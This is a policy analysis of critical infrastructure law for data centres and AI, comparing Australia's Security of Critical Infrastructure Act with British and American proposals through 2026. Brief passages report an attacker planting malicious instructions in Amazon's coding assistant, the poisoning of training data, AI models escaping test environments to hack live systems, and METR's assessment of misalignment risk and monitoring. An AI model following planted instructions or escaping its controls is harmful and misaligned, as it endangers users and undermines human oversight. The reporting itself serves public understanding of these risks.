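Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 at first covered only electricity, gas, water and ports. In December 2021 parliament extended it to 11 sectors, including "data storage or processing", and added incident reporting and emergency powers. A second act in April 2022 added risk programmes and extra duties for the most important systems.

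Australian law decides which providers to cover by their customers, whereas the British bill uses their size. A commercial provider is covered if its facilities mainly serve a government body or mainly handle "business critical data" for companies that run other critical infrastructure. This includes personal information on at least 20,000 people and the information needed to operate the infrastructure. A provider is covered for handling this data only if it knows that it holds it, so its customers have to tell it.

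This test can cover a small site that a hospital depends on, much as Kidron's amendment would in Britain. But it could miss a huge data centre that Britain's megawatt thresholds would cover, if the site only trains AI models and its customers are neither government bodies nor infrastructure companies.

Since October 2022, covered companies have had to tell the Department of Home Affairs where each critical asset is, who operates it, and who owns at least 10 per cent of it or can influence how it is run. They must report changes within 30 days. The details go into a non-public register, which officials use to look for risks such as foreign control.

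Incident reporting started in Australia in July 2022. A company has 12 hours to report a cyber incident that significantly disrupts its service, and 72 hours to report a less serious one. The 12-hour deadline is half the 24 hours allowed in Britain's bill. Reports go to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber defence agency.

Providers must also keep a written programme for managing risks from hackers, staff, suppliers, physical intrusion and natural disasters. They had until August 2023 to adopt one and until August 2024 to meet a recognised cybersecurity standard. Each year they send the regulator a board-approved report. A company that holds the government's top certificate for hosting official data is exempt from the programme but must still report on serious hazards. The exemption avoids duplicate audits but mostly benefits firms that were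 already large government suppliers.

Australia's penalties are much lower than Britain's would be. In 2025 a company without a risk programme faced a penalty of up to about A$330,000 for each breach, a small sum for a global cloud provider.

### The power to step in

The most disputed part of the 2021 act lets the government take control of the response to an attack. The home affairs minister can authorise three kinds of intervention:

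1. The department orders the company to hand over information.
2. The department orders the company to do something, or to stop doing it.
3. The Australian Signals Directorate works on the company's systems itself. Its staff may install software, change or delete data, or disconnect machines.

The minister must be satisfied that the incident affects a critical asset and puts Australia's stability, defence or national security at serious risk, and that no other regulation provides a workable response. Before ordering a company to act, the minister must also find that it is unwilling or unable to deal with the incident. For the third measure, the prime minister and the defence minister must also agree. An authorisation lasts up to 20 days. Companies that comply in good faith are protected from lawsuits, and people who disobey an order to act can go to prison.

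Technology firms objected to the bill while a parliamentary committee was examining it. Microsoft argued that officials would need too long to understand a live incident in an unfamiliar system, and that their intervention could add to the confusion. Amazon Web Services asked what would trigger the powers, how the government would know that its orders would help, and how a company could appeal. Industry groups warned that other countries might copy the law, a serious concern for cloud providers because an intervention for one government could affect customers in many countries.

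Rachel Noble, who then led the Directorate, gave the committee the best argument for the other side. She described an attack on a well-known Australian company she did not name. Her agency learned of it from the news, and the company's lawyers held up even basic information for days. After two weeks the network was still down and the Directorate could offer only general advice. Three months later hackers got in again. Her account shows the value of an order to share information, but it is weaker evidence on Microsoft's concern, which was whether intelligence staff could safely repair a modern cloud network.

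The firms won few concessions. In September 2021 the committee recommended splitting the bill, so that the emergency powers and incident reporting could pass quickly while the government consulted further on risk programmes. The government agreed. It kept the step-in power and accepted a duty to report to the committee whenever it uses the powers, but it did not give companies an independent technical panel to review orders before they take effect.

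The government is not publicly known to have used the power. The department's annual report must state how many times the minister has authorised an intervention, so its use would be hard to hide for long. The government did not intervene in 2022 when hackers stole the personal data of millions of customers from the telephone company Optus and the health insurer Medibank. Clare O'Neil, then home affairs minister, complained in February 2023 that the law had been "bloody useless" in those incidents. It was designed to get systems working again, but she needed powers to deal with the consequences of stolen data.

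Parliament responded in November 2024 by extending the first two measures beyond cyberattacks to other serious incidents and their consequences, but kept the third for cyber incidents. The same act also began regulating the data storage systems that infrastructure companies run for themselves, if a hazard there could seriously affect the main service. It let the regulator order a company to fix a seriously deficient risk programme.

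The British government has no step-in power like Australia's over data centres. Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a more drastic power for a narrower set of emergencies. Their amendment would have allowed regulations letting a minister order the shutdown of data centres or widely used AI systems in an emergency that posed a catastrophic risk. Operators would have had to install equipment for carrying out such an order and practise using it. Australia's law does not require cloud providers in general to rehearse an intervention, so one might be carried out for the first time without practice.

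### Secrecy and the evidence from Australia

Unlike the American protected information programme, Australian law protects information that companies must provide. Anyone who discloses it without authority can face up to two years in prison. At first the rules were so broad that companies were unsure whether they could share their own risk documents with advisers or other regulators. The 2024 act narrowed the rules to information whose release could cause harm, and made it clearer that a company may use its own information to run its business.

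The government also keeps its list of "systems of national significance" confidential. These are a smaller group of assets whose operators can be ordered to run cyber exercises, test for weaknesses and send technical data to the Directorate. The government said in 2023 that there were 168, some of them in data storage or processing. Hiding the names may make it a little harder for attackers to choose targets, but it also prevents customers from finding out whether their provider has to meet the higher standard.

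The published figures mostly measure activity rather than outcomes. The Australian Signals Directorate responded to 143 incidents that critical infrastructure organisations reported in the year to June 2023, up from 95 the year before. Much of the rise probably reflects increased reporting, because a new duty to report incidents took effect for most sectors in July 2022. These figures combine all sectors, so they do not show whether data centres had fewer breaches or recovered faster.

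The risk programmes are even harder to judge. The deadline for meeting a cybersecurity standard passed only in August 2024, and the regulator spent the early years mainly on educating companies before turning to enforcement. The government ordered an independent review of the act in 2025. To find out whether the programmes work, a reviewer would need the regulator's audits, and in particular the number of companies that submitted a board-approved report while leaving serious weaknesses unfixed.

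## The case for and against designating AI companies and data centres

Britain and Australia have both given data centres critical infrastructure status. The United States has not created a sector for data centres or AI, and its list still had the same 16 sectors in early December 2026. However, many data centre and AI companies already belong to one of those sectors. The big cloud companies are in the information technology sector, and frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general AI models) fit most easily there too.

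The argument in Washington is therefore about whether AI needs its own sector, with its own lead agency and council. Two events in spring 2026 made the question more urgent. In March, Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the Gulf. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, an AI model that had found thousands of serious software flaws. A year earlier, AI models had been finding fewer than 100, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. An attacker with a model like Mythos could find weaknesses faster than a hospital or water utility could fix them.

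### The Iranian strikes

Iran's Revolutionary Guards attacked the data centres with drones on 1 March 2026. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a think tank report, says they hit three Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and describes the attack as the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres able to run AI. Montgomery counts two sites, and CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers* probably explains the difference, since it lists two Amazon sites and a third data centre in Bahrain. Iranian state media said the Guards wanted to find out how the sites supported American military and intelligence work.

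Supporters of designation see the strikes as proof that a government would attack commercial servers. The disruption in Dubai and Abu Dhabi also showed that the harm could spread well beyond Amazon.

The strikes are weaker evidence that designation would help. The sites were abroad, and an American lead agency has no air defences to protect a building in Dubai. The American Security Project itself notes that no legal framework defines what the US government owes a privately owned American data centre in another country. Montgomery expects Russia and China to prefer cyberattacks to missiles against sites in the United States, and drone strikes in the Gulf provide little information about how well those sites would withstand cyberattacks.

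### What the House witnesses wanted

The House subcommittee on cybersecurity took up the question on 29 April 2026. Its chairman, Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said the current system did not make clear which agency should understand the risks to data centres, work with the industry or lead the response to an attack.

Three of the four witnesses supported some form of separate status. Robert Mayer of USTelecom, who also chairs the communications sector council, saw a benefit in data centre companies having their own council. Montgomery suggested one sector for data centres and cloud providers, because the same companies own much of both. Visner, who chairs the space industry's sharing centre, agreed that the government should treat data centres as critical infrastructure.

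The witnesses gave these views when members asked about data centres. Montgomery had been more cautious in his written testimony, where he called for a space sector but asked only that Congress make CISA explain where data centres fit among the existing sectors. He thought the explanation would help Congress decide whether data centres needed stronger support.

The fourth witness, Scott Algeier, runs the information technology sector's information-sharing centre, IT-ISAC. He took no position on creating a new sector but said that data centres were already part of the discussions on critical infrastructure.

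None of the four worked for a data centre operator. The largest operators have also said little elsewhere. The Data Center Coalition, whose members include Google, AWS and Microsoft, did not respond to questions for Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*, and AWS declined to comment. Much of the pressure for designation has come from think tanks, legislators and security companies. ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances, collected favourable comments from several security companies, which could expect more business from tougher standards.

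### A seventeenth sector for data centres

In June the American Security Project called for AI data centres to become the 17th critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as lead agency. It argues that AI now does work the government cannot easily interrupt, and counts more than 440 public sector uses in which an AI system's output is the main basis for decisions with significant effects on citizens or national security. A failure at the data centres behind these systems could affect several agencies at once.

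The strongest part of the case for designation is that no federal agency is responsible for looking at risks across different sectors together. A data centre depends on water, electricity and communications, each of which has a different lead agency. Large sites can use up to five million gallons of water a day, often from municipal utilities with very few technical staff. Someone who controlled a data centre's workload could also make its power demand jump or fall by more than 100 megawatts, which might destabilise the local grid. Data centres have already disconnected unexpectedly from the grids serving Texas and the eastern United States.

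The report also notes that no general federal rule requires background checks on people with access to AI data centres, and that companies rarely report physical intrusions to the government or the public. Officials therefore cannot judge how common intrusions are.

However, the American Security Project overestimates what designation would do. It says the lead agencies under President Biden's NSM-22 have authority to set minimum security requirements, but NSM-22 did not create that authority. CISA would still need a statute before it could order a data centre to vet its staff or report a break-in. But FERC may not need a designation to deal with sudden swings in demand, because its reliability law covers the users of the high-voltage grid as well as the companies that own it.

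Supporters could also ask for a subsector instead of a full sector. Britain made data centres a subsector of communications, and the US homeland security secretary could create one without the president, as happened with elections in 2017. A data centre subsector could have its own council. It would not solve the basic problem of having several lead agencies, but a full sector might not either, since the American Security Project proposes a separate body to coordinate water, power and data infrastructure.

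### A sector for the whole AI industry

Americans for Responsible Innovation published a broader proposal on 20 August 2026. Its researchers Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov want the president to designate everything whose main purpose is developing, training, deploying or running AI systems. They divide the industry into four parts:

- developers of AI models, including the models' weights, which are the numbers that store what a model has learned;
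- data centres and other computing facilities that run AI;
- companies that design and make AI chips, with their suppliers;
- the platforms that deliver AI services to customers.

Outside infrastructure would join the sector if someone built it specifically for AI, so the communication links between AI data centres would be included.

Kelly and Maksimov treat AI companies and data centres together mainly because many other industries rely on a few models. A flaw in one model could spread to hospitals, banks and software companies that have built products on it. In July 2025 an attacker slipped malicious instructions into Amazon's coding assistant, which developers had installed 964,000 times, and Amazon distributed the altered version through a popular marketplace. The instructions failed only because they contained a syntax error.

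Supporters of designation also argue that AI faces threats that other industries don't. An attacker can poison a model's training data, and the model may still seem to work normally. An attacker who steals the weights gets a product that cost billions of dollars to develop. Competitors can also use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers to huge numbers of questions. In April 2026 the White House told agencies to share information with companies about what it called industrial-scale distillation campaigns.

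Officials told reporters in 2024 that space was already part of too many other sectors to be a sector of its own, and that the risks to biotechnology were not distinctive enough. Kelly and Maksimov think neither objection applies to AI, because no agency regulates it on the scale its use requires and its risks are unusual.

Under one proposal, the president would name a lead agency, have intelligence agencies assess the threats to AI and share the results with companies, and list the firms whose failure would do the most damage. Companies would come under the 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. The lead agency could also coordinate financing, faster permits and emergency production powers to help build infrastructure. Separately, the proposal recommends that Congress order audits of AI data centres and develop enforceable security standards with the companies.

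Such a broad definition causes problems. CISA's first condition for a new sector is that its members do a shared job, and a chip factory and a chatbot service seem to share little except that one supplies the other. Many of the companies would also stay in the information technology sector, so they might have two councils and two sets of plans.

Another difficulty is that the legal definition of critical infrastructure depends on the harm from losing a system. Data poisoning could meet that test. Distillation and the theft of weights do not interrupt anyone's service, although they may give a foreign government a dangerous tool. The definition also does not fit the danger of AI models escaping their test environments and hacking live systems on the internet, which CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* mentions. Critical infrastructure policy mainly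 protects an industry from outside threats, while much of the concern about AI is about harm the industry itself could cause.

This does not rule out designation, since power stations are critical infrastructure and separate laws limit their pollution. But the lead agency's job, as the US has defined it so far, would cover only part of the public's worries about AI.

### Relying on the sectors that exist

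Opponents of a new sector can point out that AI companies can already join IT-ISAC to get warnings about hackers, without waiting for the president to designate a sector. Algeier wrote, in a statement the committee published with Visner's, that its members include data centre operators, cloud providers, chip makers and AI companies. It has operated since 2000, takes no government money, and runs a group for data centres.

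ANCHOR-CI makes the current system more flexible because its industry councils could admit AI companies. Matt Hayden, a former senior DHS official, told CyberScoop that the framework also lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. If so, CISA could add OpenAI or Anthropic without creating a new sector. But he may have been describing the director's power to appoint council members. Council membership gives a company a way to communicate with officials, but it does not impose security duties or by itself entitle the company to federal services.

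The administration seems to be moving away from broad sectors. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, has said the agency wants to concentrate on the "crown jewels", the systems whose loss would do most harm, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. Under that approach, CISA would pick out the few data centres that matter most, whatever sector they are in. A new sector that ran from chip plants to delivery platforms would work against this by adding another broad category.

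However, the existing arrangements have not been working well. Algeier told the subcommittee that CISA had planned to meet his data centre group to study how other services depend on data centres, but the meetings never took place because a government shutdown had furloughed the CISA team. He called CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative a "missed opportunity" and said it had never included his centre in work across sectors. In April, before ANCHOR-CI existed, the sector councils had not met their lead agencies for over a year. These failures weaken the claim that AI companies are already well served, but also the case for a new sector, which would have depended on the same staff.

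### The case for refusing

Hayden expects agencies to fight over any attempt to name a lead agency for AI. He took part in the long effort to designate space, which required every agency involved to agree on who would be in charge. AI would probably be harder, because the Commerce and Treasury departments have had more prominent roles than DHS in the administration's AI policy. Maksimov told CyberScoop that CISA was still the best choice, since it already coordinates security across departments and AI will be used in all of them.

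The White House has shown little sign of agreeing with her. In June, Ogles said a presidential order gave CISA a role in turning early access to AI models into practical advice for infrastructure operators, and that his subcommittee would watch closely how the agency did the job (House Homeland Security Committee, *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership*, 2026). By November the White House was promoting a new AI task force, and Geller reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) that officials had left CISA out of its public discussions. Experts told him the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency.

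CISA's condition is a stronger reason for doubt. The division that works with industry has lost staff even faster than the rest of the agency. Montgomery told Congress that cuts had reduced the division's staff by as much as 95 per cent, and that DHS was cutting spending on this work by a further $58 million, or 65 per cent. CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since President Trump returned to office. His latest nominee, Michael LoSapio, who runs security at the software company Palantir, had a confirmation hearing scheduled for 19 November, according to McKay (2026) in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*.

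Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told ClearanceJobs that if CISA shrinks while data centres become more important, a new label would "trade substance for ceremony". This is a good reason not to expect much from designation soon, but a less convincing reason never to designate, since a president could restore CISA's staff or choose another agency, such as the Commerce Department, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests AI models.

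Another objection is that the sectors are defined too vaguely to support rules. *Critical Risks* (Mittelsteadt, 2024), a paper from the free-market Mercatus Center, pointed out that official descriptions of the sectors include perfume makers, ride-sharing services and casinos. Mittelsteadt argued that this breadth made sense when the purpose was to share warnings as widely as possible, but that Congress was now attaching duties to the same list, starting with the 2022 law on incident reporting. He did not oppose all regulation of AI in vital systems. He wrote before the current proposals, but his concern applies to them too. A company might join an AI sector to get threat briefings, and Congress could later use that membership to decide who must follow a rule.

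Kelly and Maksimov anticipate part of this objection. They want CISA and the government's standards institute to grade AI systems by capability, use and potential for harm, so that duties fall on the systems that matter. Whether the objection still holds would depend on how strictly the agencies graded the systems.

Critics also worry about secrecy and favours to established firms. Much of what the public knows about advanced models comes from documents that developers publish and from outside testers. A sector council would let companies discuss the same subjects with officials in private, which might give them less reason to publish. Designation should affect documents less than meetings, because AI companies may already be able to submit material to the protected information programme, which uses the general definition of critical infrastructure.

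The biggest developers would probably be at the centre of a council for AI, because few companies train the most capable models. They would advise on standards that smaller rivals might have to meet. The risk may be greatest for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Jack Cable, who heads the security company Corridor, told the June hearing that no American company offered an open-weight model at the frontier and that the country needed an ecosystem of them. If a council of closed developers wrote the security baselines, it could treat publishing weights as a security failure. But Kelly and Maksimov would single out the most important firms for priority in security standards, much as European regulators put their heaviest duties on the largest cloud providers.

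### What AI companies already share

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, attempts to misuse them, and new capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. This private agreement covers some of the work of an information-sharing centre, but the public has no right to see what the members exchange.

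The members' interests align more on some subjects than others. Distillation hurts all of them, and Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told the House subcommittee that it needed much more attention. He said foreign developers used to take 12 to 18 months to match American models but now took perhaps four to six, and he doubted the growth of distillation was a coincidence. The members have less reason to tell each other about embarrassing failures in their own safety measures.

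The 2015 law protects the sharing of technical data about cyberattacks, so it would probably not cover a discovery that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Designation would not change this limit or the law's reliance on short extensions.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI sharing centre led by DHS. More than a year later, Americans for Responsible Innovation still said the industry lacked ways to share information. That claim overlooked the Frontier Model Forum and IT-ISAC, but it suggests the planned centre had made little difference by then. Some sharing happens in public instead. Sandra Joyce, head of Google's threat intelligence group, told the June hearing that Google publishes a quarterly report on how attackers use AI.

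### Disclosure laws and outside auditors

State law already requires large AI developers to disclose some safety information, even without designation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires them to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and secure unreleased models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but the office will publish anonymous summaries. A similar New York law, with a 72-hour deadline, takes effect in January 2027.

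California counts the theft of a model's weights as an incident only if it results in death or injury, a gap that matters for the designation debate. If a foreign government copied a company's best model and no one was hurt as a result, the company would not have to tell the state.

The European Union comes closer to closing that gap. Its AI Act presumes that a general model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, and the European Commission can designate other models as well. Developers of these models must assess the risks, protect the models against attack and report serious incidents. A voluntary code that helps them show compliance gives them five days to report a serious security breach, including the theft of model weights. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. The EU designates these models because of the harm they could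 cause, however, rather than the harm that losing them would cause.

Outside evaluators now work within two leading American AI developers. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can ask for narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's reports. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations publish their own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential material and ask for delays.

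Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of resident bank examiners. The comparison fits METR's access better than its authority, because an AI company chooses its evaluators and can decline to renew the arrangement, while a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. METR has still been willing to criticise Anthropic. In its October review, METR agreed with Anthropic that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from the company's models being misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. But METR attributed this more to the models' limited abilities than to Anthropic's safeguards. Evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

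The federal government relies on voluntary commitments too. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to apply.

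These arrangements complicate Kelly and Maksimov's claim that AI has a governance gap. Disclosure rules have grown quickly, and three governments require, or will soon require, some form of incident report. But most of the rules concern harm that AI models might cause the public. They cover the security of data centres much less, and a conventional critical infrastructure designation could add most there.

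### How well developers protect their models

The public knows little about whether the developers could stop a determined thief. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study from the research organisation RAND, identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including hacking, bribery and physical break-ins. It described five levels of security, the highest of which would resist the best-equipped foreign intelligence services. Kelly and Maksimov cite its finding that defending against such attackers requires secure hardware and data centres that still need much research. That finding supports their case for federal research money, which Congress could provide without designating anyone.

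Most of the available detail about AI companies' security comes from the companies themselves. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had introduced more than 100 security controls with its Claude Opus 4 model, including a requirement that two people approve access to the weights and a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that stored them. Because weights are very large files, the limit would make them slow to copy and give staff a better chance of noticing a theft. Anthropic designed the measures to stop criminals and other groups outside government, and did not promise that they would keep out a foreign intelligence service intent on stealing its models.

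Companies have also kept quiet about breaches. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI told its staff but not the public or the FBI, because it judged that no customer data had been taken and that the hacker had no links to a foreign government. It may have been right about both, but a company is badly placed to decide alone whether a foreign state has hacked it, and the FBI might have recognised the methods.

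This is the best example in favour of the incident reporting that Kelly and Maksimov want. The 2022 law could require such reporting once CISA finishes the rule, but the rule might well cover OpenAI even without designation, because it is a large information technology company. Designation would then add less to incident reporting than the proposal suggests.

### Drones, permits and trespass

Some laws give owners of critical infrastructure special protection on the ground and in the air, and data centre companies could benefit from these even without a federal sector of their own. Under a 2016 law, certain sites can ask the Federal Aviation Administration to restrict drones overhead. The law covers critical infrastructure "such as" energy facilities, along with refineries, chemical plants and amusement parks. It doesn't list data centres, so their owners would have to persuade the agency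 that they qualified, and official status would make that easier. The agency was slow to write the rule for these requests, and in June 2025 President Trump ordered it to propose one. A flight restriction could help a company deal with hobbyists or spies photographing a site, but it would not stop drones like those that hit Amazon in the Gulf.

Faster permitting is an even clearer example of something the government can do without a designation. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up federal approvals for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts for AI. Both groups that want designation also want data centres built faster. The American Security Project says about 60 per cent of the data centre capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026, mainly for lack of power. It argues that spare capacity makes the country safer, because work can move elsewhere when one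 site fails. Spare capacity does help in an outage, but new sites also give attackers more targets and put more load on the grid.

Business groups already use the term "critical infrastructure" to win over state legislators. In April 2026 the Texas Association of Business, the state's largest business lobby, told a Texas House committee studying data centres that the facilities "are critical infrastructure in Texas' modern economy" (*TAB Provides Testimony to Texas House State Affairs Interim Committee*, 2026). The phrase had no legal effect there, but it suggests to legislators that a data centre belongs with power stations and waterworks, and that anyone who wants to block one is threatening a necessity.

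Local opponents mostly complain about electricity bills, water, noise, the loss of farmland and tax breaks. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks the disputes, counted 142 activist groups in 24 states by March 2025 and estimated that opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects in about two years. In December 2025 more than 230 environmental groups asked Congress for a national moratorium on new data centres. The American Security Project, which wants the industry protected, gives some support to the concern about water, citing a projection that data centres in Texas could use up to 399 billion gallons a year by 2030, or 6.6 per cent of the state's total.

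Residents can also fairly question whether every data centre is critical. Some run hospital records systems, while others train new models or generate advertising images. The buildings look alike, and planners may not know which work a site will do. Designating the whole sector would strengthen a developer's position at a planning hearing regardless of what the site did.

The state trespass laws that followed the pipeline protests increased penalties for protesters, but they would generally apply at data centres only if legislatures added data centres to the listed sites, as some lawmakers have tried to do. The American Security Project reports that protesters and anti-AI groups have thrown homemade explosives at generators and other equipment outside data centres. Ordinary criminal law already punishes such attacks severely, so the new penalties would matter more for people who enter a site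 and peacefully block work there. Laws modelled on Oklahoma's can treat such a blockade as a felony.
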